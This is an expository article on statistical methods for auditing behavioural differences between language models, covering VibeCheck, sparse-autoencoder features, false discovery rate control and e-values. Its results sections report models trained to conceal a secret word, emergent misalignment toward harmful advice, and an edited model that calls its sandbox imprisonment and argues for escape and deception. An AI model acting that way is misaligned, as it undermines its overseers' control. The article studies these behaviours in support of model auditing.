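Stating the goal and using the judge both helped, but the best version still gave the right answer only about a quarter of the time. The experiments used 2023 models, and current ones would probably do much better. On 100 real problems, stating the goal raised the share of hypotheses that the researchers rated relevant from 52% to 79%.

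Giving a proposer a goal only helps it find differences that somebody already has in mind. If OpenAI's staff had asked a proposer to look for harmful advice, they would not have found the goblins.

### Descriptions that identify the model

Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) designed VibeCheck for language models. It compares two replies to the same prompt and expresses each difference as a scale with two ends, such as formal to friendly, which they call a vibe.

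In VibeCheck, GPT-4o reads 20 prompts with both models' replies, five prompts at a time, and proposes scales on which the replies differ. It then merges duplicate scales and keeps the most common. Two cheaper models judge which reply in each pair is higher on each scale. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and an answer that changes with the order counts as a tie. VibeCheck drops a scale if the judges agree little more than they would by chance, or if neither of the compared models is consistently higher on it.

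A simple classifier then uses the remaining scores to predict which model wrote which reply. VibeCheck shows the proposer the pairs that the classifier got wrong, asks it for scales that capture what the existing ones miss, and repeats the process.

Dunlap and colleagues used VibeCheck to compare Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous replies. After three rounds, a classifier using ten scales identified the model with 80% accuracy on held-out data. After one round, accuracy was 69%, lower than the 72% from ten generic scales that GPT-4o had written without seeing any replies. VibeCheck's advantage therefore came from the later rounds, which drew on the classifier's mistakes.

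This makes VibeCheck a classifier two-sample test with readable features. With 839 held-out pairs, the accuracy of random guessing would have a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so an accuracy of 80% is overwhelming evidence that the models differ. The scales also show that Llama joked more, used more bold and italic text, and commented less on ethics.

Accuracy was even higher in two other comparisons. Five scales separated GPT-4o from Llama 3.1 405B with 97% accuracy on math problems that both had solved correctly, and ten scales separated two models' image captions with 99% accuracy. But the differences that identify a model may not matter to anyone. The best clue on the math problems was whether the solution had labeled steps. On Chatbot Arena, VibeCheck's scales predicted users' votes with 61% accuracy, no better than the generic scales.

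VibeCheck also missed an important difference between ChatGPT's answers and humans' answers, which is that ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts. This was one of ten differences that researchers had summarized in an earlier study, after 200 people compared answers from both. VibeCheck found most of the others. A proposer needs knowledge of the subject to detect a false claim, whereas it can detect a formal tone from the text alone.

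The judges have the same weakness. In one example, the two models gave conflicting answers about which way a parabola opens, and a judge rated Llama's wrong answer as more accurate. Dunlap and colleagues also warn that repeated runs can produce different scales.

### Sparse autoencoders

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, start from a fixed list of tens of thousands of concepts instead of a proposer's impressions. When a language model processes a token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A single number in such a list rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a list of activations x into a much longer list a, in which almost every entry is zero, and then tries to reconstruct x from a:

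a = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂a + b₂

The function σ typically replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to bring the reconstruction x̂ close to x, with a penalty for nonzero entries in a. Since only a few entries can be active at once, each entry, called a feature, tends to stand for one recognizable concept, such as dogs.

The autoencoder doesn't have to come from either of the models under comparison. Jiang and colleagues pass all the replies through a third model, the reader, which was Llama 3.3 70B with an autoencoder of 65,536 features. The method has four steps:

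1. For each reply, record which features are active on at least one token.
2. For each feature, calculate the share of each model's replies in which it is active, and subtract one share from the other.
3. Take the 200 features with the largest gaps. For each one, show a language model ten texts that activate the feature and ten that don't, and ask it to write a label.
4. Have a language model combine the labels into at most ten hypotheses, and have a judge check these against the replies.

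The second step calculates the gap Q(h) − P(h) for tens of thousands of yes/no questions at once, without anyone having to think of the questions first.

Among ten recent models, the method found that Grok-4 was the most likely to end with an offer of further help, doing so 46 percentage points more often than GPT-5, which came second. The method also found that LLaVA-NeXT, a model for text and images, tended to insert words like "nobody" and "everybody" where they made no sense, unlike the text model from which it was fine-tuned. Standard benchmarks would not have tested for this.

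In another experiment, a line telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated made its answers to coding problems more structured, by 19 percentage points. A line saying that it was deployed in production had a similar effect (18 points), so the change more likely came from adding an instruction than from telling the model it was being tested.

The features can also link a behavior to the prompts that trigger it. In data used to fine-tune Tülu 3, an open model, Jiang and colleagues found that features for math and lists in the prompts tended to occur together with a feature for hope in the replies. Many of the sample solutions contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The model had learned to use the phrase, especially for questions that had several parts and included a character, and sometimes for coding questions. A language model that searched the same data for patterns did not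 find this pattern.

In a comparison of one model with nine others, the autoencoder method used about an eighth as many tokens as asking a language model to list the differences, and more of its hypotheses held up. With only two models, as in an audit of fine-tuning, it used about half as many tokens. Its hypotheses then held up about as often and covered a similar or slightly smaller share of the replies. On two collections of texts with known differences, the autoencoder's top features scored 0.75 and 0.80 for similarity to the true answer, while a description by GPT-5 scored 0.90 and 0.78.

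The method can only find differences that its features represent. Of the 65,536 features, 61,521 had labels. Jiang and colleagues suggest the rest are missing because Goodfire, the company that released the autoencoder, had removed many harmful features. The removed features may be the most important ones for an audit of harmful behavior.

### Two methods on the same models

Kempf and colleagues compared the two methods directly. They took 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and generated one reply per prompt from each model. They then used both methods to search these replies for differences.

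Their first method is similar to VibeCheck, but it reads every pair of replies instead of a small sample:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between the two replies to each prompt.
2. A program replaces the models' names with the same placeholder, converts each difference into an embedding, and groups similar ones together. Because of the placeholder, "A is longer" and "B is longer" end up in the same group.
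3. Gemini summarizes each group as one hypothesis.
4. The majority of the differences in a group decides which model the hypothesis is about. If the majority is below 65%, the group is dropped.

Reading every pair makes it easier to find rare behavior, which a sample of 20 pairs can easily miss.

The second method follows Jiang and colleagues, with two important changes. The reader now sees the prompt as well as the reply, because the meaning of "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the user asked about helping a friend or hurting one. The method also produces up to 40 hypotheses instead of ten.

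A judge, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checked the hypotheses on 500 held-out prompts. For each prompt, it saw both replies in random order and decided which one fitted the hypothesis better, or that neither did. It didn't know which model the hypothesis was about. Let J be 1 if the judge picks the model that the hypothesis names, −1 if it picks the other model, and 0 if it picks neither. For n prompts,

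frequency = (number of prompts where J is 1 or −1) / n

accuracy = (number of prompts where J is 1) / (number of prompts where J is 1 or −1)

Frequency measures how often the hypothesis applies, and accuracy measures how often it then points to the right model. Earlier work had mostly used a single score, the share of prompts where the hypothesis is right minus the share where it is wrong. This equals

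frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

and can give the same value to very different findings. A hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right scores 0.1. So does one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time. The first could describe a rare but dangerous habit, and the second is barely better than a coin toss.

### Risky financial advice

The first modified model was the small Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. This kind of training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior starts to behave badly in other areas. Both methods found that the modified model gave harmful advice. The table shows five of their hypotheses, with the single score calculated from the formula above.

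| Method | The modified model... | Accuracy | Frequency | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 0.03 |
| Language model | gives much shorter replies | 94.2% | 82.6% | 0.73 |
| Language model | makes up facts and details | 71.3% | 39.1% | 0.17 |
| Autoencoder | gives counterintuitive or potentially harmful advice, often as an overconfident, simple solution | 96.5% | 17.2% | 0.16 |
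| Autoencoder | uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harm | 91.1% | 9.0% | 0.07 |

The first hypothesis was right in all 17 cases where it applied. If the judge had picked models at random, the chance of this would have been 1 in 131,072. But ranking the hypotheses by the single score would put this one last, far below the one about length.

The 3.4% depends on the prompt bank, since many WildChat prompts don't ask for advice. It also depends on the wording. The autoencoder method's wording applied five times as often, but it also covers advice that is merely counterintuitive or overconfident, so some of those 86 cases may not be harmful.

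Only the language-model method detected the drop from 496 to 68 tokens per reply, although this was by far the biggest change. The autoencoder method probably missed it because it records only whether a feature is active anywhere in a reply. A long reply has more chances to activate almost any feature, so a difference in length shows up as small gaps in many features rather than a gap in a single "length" feature.

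The missing harmful features may also explain why the autoencoder method described the dangerous advice so indirectly, since Kempf and colleagues used an autoencoder from the same company. They did not test this.

### The assumption neither method found

The second modified model, a small Gemma model, had the hidden assumption that the user is a woman. Both methods identified that its replies were shorter and sometimes repetitive, and the language-model method also found that it made up more facts. These differences were real but were only side effects of the fine-tuning.

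To find out why both methods had missed the assumption, Kempf and colleagues first checked that the fine-tuning had worked. When they asked the model questions such as what to wear to a wedding, it assumed that the user was a woman. They then had another model rate how likely each of the 1,000 prompts was to bring out the assumption, and only 57 seemed suitable.

The shortage of suitable prompts is only part of the explanation, because the models also behaved alike on the suitable prompts. When the team sampled 200 replies from each model to each of the 57 prompts, both models assumed a female user in less than 7% of their replies, with no significant difference between them. Even at 7%, the original data would have contained only about four such replies from each model. A larger search with the 513 most suitable prompts out of almost 20,000 gave the same result. More replies to prompts like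 these would therefore not have helped. To find the assumption, the team would have needed different questions, like the one about the wedding.

The judge was unreliable on this topic too. Two replies about what to pack for Morocco both recommended modest clothing, "especially for women", but the judge labeled only the first as assuming a female user. If a difference is this hard to recognize, a method could miss it even when it appears in the replies.

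### Two versions of Gemini

Kempf and colleagues also compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview version from September 2025. Google hadn't documented the differences they found. This is common. *Silent Updates* (2026) reports that AI companies announce new models much more consistently than changes in the behavior of existing ones.

Both methods found that the preview version used more tables and headings, and the autoencoder method also found more mathematical notation. These claims are easy to check without a judge because tables and equations contain recognizable symbols. The share of replies with a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. The judge found that the hypothesis about tables applied to 11.4% of the held-out prompts, reasonably close to the increase of 13.2 percentage points. This is good evidence that the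 judge can measure a visible habit, but it is little evidence of how well the judge recognizes harmful advice or false claims.

Many of the other hypotheses were much weaker. Average accuracy was above 87% with either method for both fine-tuned models, but for the two Gemini versions it was 72% with the autoencoder method and 63% with the language-model method, where chance is 50%. Fine-tuning a small model on a narrow task changes its behavior a lot, so these methods look better on such models than they would on a typical update to a commercial model.

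### Too narrow, too vague or beside the point

In the study by Kempf and colleagues, the two methods had similar average accuracy and frequency, and neither was clearly better overall. The methods tended to make different mistakes.

The autoencoder method's hypotheses were often too narrow. For example, the language-model method reported that the Gemini preview "uses tables", while the autoencoder method reported that it used more of the pipe and hyphen characters that make up a table. Some hypotheses also mixed important findings with trivial ones, as in the one about connecting words in sentences that encourage harm. If the judge confirms such a hypothesis, it is unclear which part was confirmed. Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem in 2022 by ending the proposer's output at the first comma.

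Language models tend to be too vague instead. Dunlap and colleagues tell theirs not to propose scales like "content quality", because two people could rate the same replies differently on such a scale. Jiang and colleagues saw the same contrast when a language model produced "flawed reasoning" and the autoencoder produced "asking clarifying question". The autoencoder's description is easier to check, but the language model's would be more worrying if true.

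Stylistic differences can crowd out more important ones because they appear in most replies, while harmful advice appears in a few. VibeCheck makes this worse by keeping the most common proposals. Kempf and colleagues tried to correct for it by having three language models rate, from 1 to 5, how interesting each hypothesis would be if true. The 1.67 for the claim about shorter replies seems reasonable, but the claim about unethical, dangerous or harmful advice got only 2.67, while the one about connecting words got 4.33. The raters had instructions to reward novelty and specificity, which may be why they undervalued a plain statement of the main danger. I would not use such ratings to decide which hypotheses a safety team reads.

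Starting from the most sensitive signal doesn't solve the problem either. Kempf and colleagues also searched the Gemini replies for the points where the two versions disagreed most about the next token, let both versions continue from those points 20 times, and asked a language model to describe the differences. Most concerned formatting, such as whether an equation began with one dollar sign or two. A tiny change in formatting can completely change which token comes next, while a change in the quality of advice may be spread over a whole paragraph.

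The hidden assumption about gender shows how much all of these methods depend on the prompt bank. A team can add prompts about behaviors that worry it, but only if someone already suspects those behaviors. It can also search automatically for inputs that reveal differences. *Explaining Differences Between Model Pairs in Natural Language through Sample Learning* (Malladi, Menon and colleagues, 2025) does this for classifiers. It generates inputs on which two classifiers agree or disagree, and a language model then describes the pattern. The paper does not test the method on chatbots, whose open-ended replies are harder to compare than a classifier's labels.

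A developer who has the weights of both models can also look for differences that don't appear in the replies. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) use one network trained to describe a model's activations in words and another that reconstructs the activations from the description. They run the same text through the base model and the modified model, subtract one set of activations from the other, and have the first network describe the difference.

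The description contained the secret word for most of the tested models that had been trained to conceal one. The most informative activations came from tokens before the user's question, so the method worked without the modified model having to write anything, which could reduce the dependence on the prompt bank. The method detected emergent misalignment better than a baseline that used only the models' outputs, but not as well as the best existing methods for comparing models.

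## Experiments on whether described differences are real

If we ask a language model how two sets of replies differ, it will almost always name a difference, even when there is none. Pope and colleagues compared a small Llama model with a version trained to forget Harry Potter. They had GPT-5 read the models' replies to 135 groups of prompts about opinions and personality and describe how the models differed in each group. None of the 135 descriptions passed a test on new replies.

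A description can fail a test of whether the difference it describes is real because the description is false or because the test has too little statistical power. Either way, a developer who has only the description has no good reason to act on it.

### One hypothesis per cluster

Pope and colleagues built their method to find the side effects of changing a model. It has six steps:

1. Sort the prompt bank into clusters of related prompts.
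2. Have the base model and the modified model answer the same prompts at the same settings, in up to 112 tokens.
3. Keep some prompts in each cluster, with all the replies to them, as held-out data.
4. Show the proposer (GPT-5) 20 pairs of the remaining replies and ask for one hypothesis of at most 100 words about how their content differs.
5. Show the judge, a cheaper open model from the Qwen family, the hypothesis and a single held-out reply with its prompt. The judge doesn't know which model wrote the reply. It rates from 0 to 100 how well the reply fits the description of the base model.
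6. Test whether the base model's replies get higher scores than the modified model's.

The experiments used three prompt banks. Persona contains 135 categories, such as agreeableness or the desire for power, with 1,000 statements in each. Each prompt asks the model whether it would say one of the statements. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and a program sorted the questions into 15 clusters. BOLD has 23,679 openings of Wikipedia sentences for the model to finish, sorted into 50 clusters.

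Both models answer the same prompts because a difference in topic could otherwise look like a difference in behavior. The third step splits the data by prompt rather than by reply, because a model often gives nearly the same answer when it gets the same prompt twice. If one of those answers went to the proposer and the other to the judge, the held-out data would not be new.

The sixth step uses the Mann–Whitney test, which depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the judge gives three base replies 80, 60 and 55, and three modified replies 70, 30 and 20. The base reply scores higher in seven of the nine pairs with one reply from each model, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. Six scores can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and 4 of them give the base group an AUC at least that high, so the p-value is 4/20, or 20%.

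For larger samples, a formula replaces the counting. If the hypothesis is useless and the judge makes N ratings, half for each model, the AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard error of about 1/√(3N). Pope and colleagues used between 80 and 400 ratings per hypothesis. With 120 ratings, the standard error is 0.053, so a single hypothesis needs an AUC of at least 0.587 to pass at the 5% level.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg correction

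Testing 135 useless hypotheses at the 5% level would accept almost seven of them on average. Pope and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among those reported. BH ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one at rank i a limit of (i/m) × q, where q is the highest acceptable false discovery rate. It finds the last p-value in the ranking that is within its limit, then accepts that hypothesis and all those ranked before it.

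Suppose we test five hypotheses about the email assistant, with q = 5%:

| Rank | The modified model... | p-value | Limit | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gives shorter replies | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | gives more harmful advice | 0.013 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | asks fewer questions | 0.034 | 0.03 | No |
| 4 | is less polite | 0.038 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 5 | uses more jargon | 0.200 | 0.05 | No |

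The highest rank with a p-value within its limit is 4, so BH accepts the first four hypotheses, including the third, whose p-value is above its limit. The Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of at most 0.01 for each hypothesis and accept only the first.

The number of false findings we should expect explains the limits. Five useless hypotheses would produce on average 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 p-values below 0.04. We found four such p-values, so at most about 0.2/4 = 5% of these findings should be false.

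Each strong finding therefore makes it easier for weaker ones to pass. When Pope and colleagues tested 135 hypotheses with 120 ratings each, a hypothesis would have needed an AUC of about 0.68 to pass alone. In one comparison 108 passed, which raised the p-value limit to 4% and lowered the required AUC to about 0.59. The guarantee applies to the list as a whole, so with 108 findings we should expect up to five false ones, probably among those that barely passed.

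### Planted personas

Pope and colleagues tested whether the method recovers a known difference by comparing two copies of the same Gemini model, one of which they told to answer like a certain kind of person, such as a Hindu, a narcissist or someone who wants power. They tried 36 personas, four times each. For each persona, they looked only at the 35 clusters about other subjects. A second language model then checked whether each validated hypothesis named the planted persona.

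Of the 35 hypotheses per run, 34.6 passed on average, with a mean AUC of 0.94. In every run, at least one hypothesis named the persona, and on average 65% of the clusters produced such a hypothesis. For example, the copy with the Hindu persona mentioned the Vedas and dharma when answering a question about same-sex attraction, and the proposer identified this difference.

Recovery in every run is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a run needs only one match among 35 hypotheses to count. A model judged which hypotheses matched. On a sample of 60 hypotheses, its judgments agreed with those of two human raters 83% and 77% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other (77%). The persona opposed to LGBTQ rights had matches in only 10% of clusters, and some of those could be the model's mistakes. The average share of clusters with matches, 65%, is much stronger evidence.

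About a third of the hypotheses passed validation without naming the persona. Their mean AUC was 0.90, compared with 0.96 for those that named it. They also worked in other clusters, with a mean AUC of 0.82. They would look like excellent findings in an audit by either measure.

Pope and colleagues report that these hypotheses typically described related but less specific traits. The instructions probably contributed, because they required every persona to speak directly, as if the opinions were its own, while the unmodified model tended to answer that it was an AI without personal opinions. The hypothesis that one model talks like a person and the other like an AI would therefore distinguish the two for almost any persona. That hypothesis would be true, but a developer would not learn from it that the model had taken on a narcissistic persona.

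The clusters also differed in how many personas their prompts exposed. The prompts about LGBTQ rights exposed 87% of the other personas, although the LGBTQ-rights persona was the hardest to find. Gemini was reluctant to express hostility, but its answers to these prompts helped reveal which persona it was imitating.

### Distillation, editing and unlearning

Pope and colleagues then compared three real pairs of models. The first modification was distillation, which trained a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The second directly edited the weights of a Llama 3 model to change ten facts. The third was the Harry Potter unlearning. The table gives averages over three runs.

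| Modification | Prompt bank | Hypotheses tested | Passed | AUC in own cluster | AUC in other clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Persona | 135 | 108 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Distillation | BOLD | 50 | 25.3 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Distillation | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Ten edited facts | Persona | 135 | 41 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Ten edited facts | BOLD | 50 | 37.3 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
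| Ten edited facts | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Unlearning | Persona | 135 | 0 | – | – |
| Unlearning | BOLD | 50 | 10 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Unlearning | TruthfulQA | 15 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

Unlearning had the fewest findings even though each of its hypotheses got 400 ratings, compared with 200 for the edited facts and 120 for distillation, so a lack of data can't explain the gap. But the zero findings for Persona rule out only large changes. With 135 hypotheses and 400 ratings each, the test has 80% power to make a first discovery only if the AUC is about 0.62 or higher.

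**Distillation.** The distilled model reasoned step by step and stayed on the question, while the original digressed into anecdotes, called itself a Luddite and asked for a hug. The distilled model also rejected harm and deception more consistently and spoke in favor of human oversight. Pope and colleagues suggest that it acquired these tendencies from DeepSeek-R1, whose training relied heavily on human feedback.

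The Persona benchmark, a standard test, would have missed some of these differences because it measures how likely a model is to begin its answer with "Yes" or "No". On statements about narcissism, the distilled model's probability of agreement rose by less than four percentage points, but the model now analyzed the meaning of the statement instead of bluntly endorsing or rejecting it. The hypothesis for that cluster had an AUC of 0.90.

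**Edited facts.** The edits were supposed to affect ten answers. One changed Abel Seyler's place of death to Tirana, the capital of Albania, and another placed someone's death in Tajikistan. Afterwards the model repeatedly brought up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. When asked to complete sentences about film and television actors, it described them as exiles, political prisoners and victims of assassination. The hypothesis describing this behavior had an AUC of 0.88 in its own cluster and 0.56 in others, as expected for a claim about actors. The model also turned ordinary questions into questionnaires with rating scales.

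The most alarming reported difference, an "ethical drift" towards dominance and a greater willingness to justify harm or deception, is also one of the most weakly supported. One hypothesis behind it is that the edited model describes a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing an AI, as imprisonment and more often argues for escape. Its AUC was 0.58, near the lowest value that could pass, and 0.49 in other clusters, no better than guessing. A hypothesis about using deception for good ends scored 0.58, and 0.52 in other clusters. The ethical drift may be real, but a developer should test for it again on new prompts before concluding that editing ten facts made a model more dangerous.

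The choice of judge matters most for such weak findings. When Pope and colleagues replaced the Qwen judge with a Gemini model, the average number of validated hypotheses per prompt bank stayed at about 53 for distillation but fell from 29 to 14 for the edited facts.

**Unlearning.** On BOLD, the model modified to forget Harry Potter more often left blanks, gave vague answers or got people's roles wrong. None of the hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter. The method used prompts unrelated to the intended change and still detected damage to the model's general knowledge, although the damage was mild and the highest AUC was 0.64.

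### Validated is not the same as true

A hypothesis passes if it helps the judge tell the two models apart. The judge never checks each clause separately, so a hypothesis can pass even if some of its clauses are false.

The full text of the hypotheses shows how this happens. According to one validated hypothesis about unlearning, the modified model leans towards speculation and absurd or contradictory answers, such as "Gregory Peck in a chicken costume". That costume presumably appeared in one of the 20 replies that the proposer read. It is very unlikely to be a recurring feature of the model's answers, but the general claim was useful enough for the whole hypothesis to pass, with an AUC of 0.59.

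Pope and colleagues explain that selecting hypotheses by how well they discriminate between models favors long statements that combine many clues. To illustrate, suppose each clause gives the judge an independent, normally distributed clue whose average differs between the two models by half a standard deviation, and the judge adds up the clues. One clause gives an AUC of 0.64, and four give 0.76. If we add a fifth clause that is false and contributes only noise, the AUC falls to 0.74, which is still well above the 0.64 for any true clause alone.

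The distillation results provide some evidence of this. Pope and colleagues shortened six of the hypotheses by hand and had the judge rate replies again. The average AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.75. The statement about narcissism lost the most, falling from 0.90 to 0.75, while two of the six improved. Shorter statements can keep most of the originals' power, and they are much easier to check.

The published method deals with long statements by having GPT-5 summarize the validated hypotheses as themes, such as "harm avoidance and honesty". The themes are easier to read, but nobody has tested them. The false discovery rate applies only to the hypotheses. Pope and colleagues list testing the themes as future work.

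Common behaviors also tend to get higher AUCs than rare ones. The harmful-advice hypothesis of Kempf and colleagues applied to only 3.4% of prompts. If 3.4% of the modified model's replies fit such a description and none of the base model's do, the AUC is 0.5 + 0.034/2 = 0.517. With 400 ratings, a hypothesis like this would pass on its own only about 15% of the time, assuming the judge's ratings of harmless replies vary at random.

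Most of that loss comes from the rating scale. If the judge answered yes or no and made no mistakes, all the harmless replies would be tied and add no noise. The test would then amount to counting harmful replies, and its power would be about 80% with the same 400 replies. For a rare danger, it is better to ask the judge whether a reply contains it than to have the judge rate how much the reply resembles one model.

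### When agents rely on their own judgment

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured how often AI agents report patterns that don't exist. An agent had between 400 and 900 queries to investigate another model and report patterns in its behavior. The five tasks were to find out:

- for which dishes a model writes longer recipes in French than in English
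- on which topics it answers without hedging
- when it draws cats of a certain color
- when it draws right-handed people
- which visual patterns it can mirror correctly

Such tasks have no list of true answers, so Madras and colleagues tried to replicate every reported pattern with 100 new queries. The simplest measure counts a pattern as false if the new p-value is above 0.05, but this mislabels real patterns that are too small for 100 queries to confirm. Their main measure estimates the number of false patterns by doubling the number with p-values above 0.5, because the p-value of a false pattern is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If 3 out of 10 reported patterns have p-values above 0.5, the estimate is that 6 are false.

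Madras and colleagues tried five ways of searching without any statistical test and estimated their false discovery rates, averaged over the tasks, at roughly 40% to 95%. Asking the model to describe its own behavior was particularly unreliable on the text tasks, where an estimated 93% of the resulting claims were false. The best method was an agent that logged everything it had seen and used the log to choose its next queries. Its estimated false discovery rate was 27% on the text tasks and 53% on the image tasks.

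In one case, this agent reported that an image model failed to mirror Chinese characters correctly at least 90% of the time. In the replication, the model succeeded in 95 of 100 attempts. The agent had presumably seen a few failures and mistaken them for a pattern.

Rates on single tasks ranged from 8% to 100% and depended heavily on the model running the agent. One method, which searches for unusual cases and adapts its queries to earlier replies, had a rate of 83% on the recipe task when Gemini 3.5 Flash ran it and 8% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The rates from this study are therefore a poor guide to how another agent would perform, and that agent's claims would need their own test.

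### E-values

An agent that chooses what to test next creates two problems for BH. It may return to a promising hypothesis several times, and repeating a test until the p-value falls below 5% raises the false positive rate well above 5%. Its hypotheses may also depend on each other in complicated ways. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) notes that the BH guarantee requires the p-values to be either independent or positively dependent in a certain way.

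E-values avoid both problems. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the money held by a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ending up with $20 or more, since the average would otherwise exceed $1. A large e-value is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis.

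Madras and colleagues convert p-values with the formula

e = κ p^(κ−1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. For κ = 0.5 this is 1/(2√p), so a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5 and a p-value of 0.64 becomes 0.625. If the agent runs a second batch of queries on the same hypothesis, it multiplies the two e-values. Two batches with p-values of 0.01 give 25, while a good batch followed by a poor one gives 3.1. The agent can look at the result after each batch and decide whether to continue, because the average of the product still can't exceed 1 under the null hypothesis.

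Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, developed a version of BH for these numbers, called e-BH. It ranks the e-values of K hypotheses from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which

e₍ₖ₎ ≥ K / (αk)

where e₍ₖ₎ is the k-th largest e-value and α is the highest acceptable false discovery rate. It then accepts the top k hypotheses.

The proof that this works takes only a few lines, as *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) shows:

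1. Suppose e-BH accepts R hypotheses. Each false one among them adds 1/R to the share of false findings.
2. Every accepted hypothesis has an e-value of at least K/(αR), so 1/R is at most α/K times its e-value.
3. The share of false findings is therefore at most α/K times the sum of the e-values of all the false hypotheses, whether accepted or not.
4. Each of those e-values has an average of at most 1, and there are at most K of them, so the expected share is at most α.

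e-BH needs no assumption about dependence between hypotheses because the last step adds up averages, and the average of a sum doesn't depend on how its terms are related. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), the guarantee also holds if the decision to stop collecting data depends on the results so far.

This freedom reduces statistical power. With κ = 0.5, the five p-values for the email assistant become e-values between 1.1 and 7.9. At α = 5%, the largest would have to reach 100, or the top four would each have to reach 25, so e-BH accepts none of the hypotheses where BH accepted four. An e-value of 25 requires a p-value of 0.0004. Wang and Ramdas say that e-BH will typically not be more powerful than BH if e-values can only be obtained by converting valid p-values. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) adds that the actual false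 discovery rate of e-BH is often much lower than the target, which also reduces power.

Madras and colleagues added e-BH to each of the five search methods, with a target false discovery rate of 10%. The agent spent half of its queries searching and the other half testing what it had found. This brought the false discovery rates, averaged over the tasks, down to around the target, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average. Some of that loss comes from searching with half as many queries rather than from the strictness of e-BH.

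The results for the agent with the log suggest that this tradeoff is worthwhile. On the text tasks, the agent had reported 7.5 patterns per run, of which 4.0 replicated. With e-BH it reported 3.2, of which 3.0 replicated. Per run, e-BH therefore removed one pattern that replicated and more than three that did not.

Even with E-BH, the estimated false discovery rate on the task about right-handedness was still 29% when the patterns came from asking the model about itself. Madras and colleagues suspect that some hypotheses were worded too loosely to test properly, in which case the test and the replication may have measured different things under the same description.

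### DISCO

E-BH requires fixing the number of hypotheses, K, in advance. On the recipe task, an agent with 900 queries in batches of 30 could test up to 30 hypotheses, so K has to be 30. If the agent returns to promising hypotheses and tests only 12 different ones, K is still 30. At α = 10%, a single finding would then need an e-value of 300 instead of the 120 needed with K = 12.

Using the actual number would break the proof if the agent can see its results. An agent could stop adding hypotheses just when a lucky false one was about to be accepted, so K would depend on the e-values. Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, prevents most of this by restricting what the agent knows and how long it can pursue a hypothesis:

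- When choosing what to test next, the agent sees only whether the evidence for each earlier hypothesis is weak, moderate or strong. It doesn't see the model's replies or the exact e-values.
- It stops testing a hypothesis once the e-value reaches 50 or after three batches.

A calculation then adjusts α for the information that still gets through. The resulting guarantee doesn't cover runs in which a false hypothesis reaches an e-value of 50. Madras and colleagues estimate that this happens in about 3% of runs on average.

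On the text tasks, DISCO made 7.1 discoveries per run that replicated, compared with 4.4 for an otherwise similar agent that uses e-BH with the maximum K. On the image tasks, the counts were 6.9 and 4.1. The estimated false discovery rate was 1% or less for both agents, far below the 10% limit. On the mirroring task, however, both found only about one pattern per run.

These averages include a second version of DISCO whose agent sees the replies and exact e-values but gets a weaker adjustment. On the text tasks, the restricted version made 8.9 replicated discoveries, compared with 5.3 for the second version, so hiding the replies from the agent doesn't seem to have hurt its search.

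A simpler rule accepts a hypothesis and stops testing it once its e-value is high enough, without correcting for the number of hypotheses. It did surprisingly well, with 7.9 replicated discoveries per run on the text tasks and 5.9 on the image tasks, also at an estimated false discovery rate of about 1%. But it does not guarantee a limit on that rate, and it exceeded the permitted rate in simulations where real patterns were rare. An audit of a small update is more like those simulations, since most of the proposed differences may be false.

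### From one model to two

Madras and colleagues looked for patterns within one model, but e-BH and DISCO require only a valid test for each hypothesis, so they could also be used to compare two models. The agent would send each prompt to both models and test whether a behavior is more common in one. Their agents already had tests that compare two samples, and the recipe task involved a similar comparison between French and English replies. Each query would require two replies, and both models would have to stay unchanged during the audit. A developer can ensure that the models don't change, but a customer of a commercial service can't.

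The false discovery rates don't carry over to comparisons of two models, where the nearest equivalent is the share of hypotheses that failed validation in Pope and colleagues' experiments. On the Persona prompts, this was 20% for distillation, 70% for the edited facts and 100% for unlearning. Some of the rejected hypotheses may have been true but too weak for the test to confirm. Still, a team that skipped validation would have received 135 fluent descriptions in each case, with nothing to show that the unlearning descriptions were much less reliable than the distillation ones.

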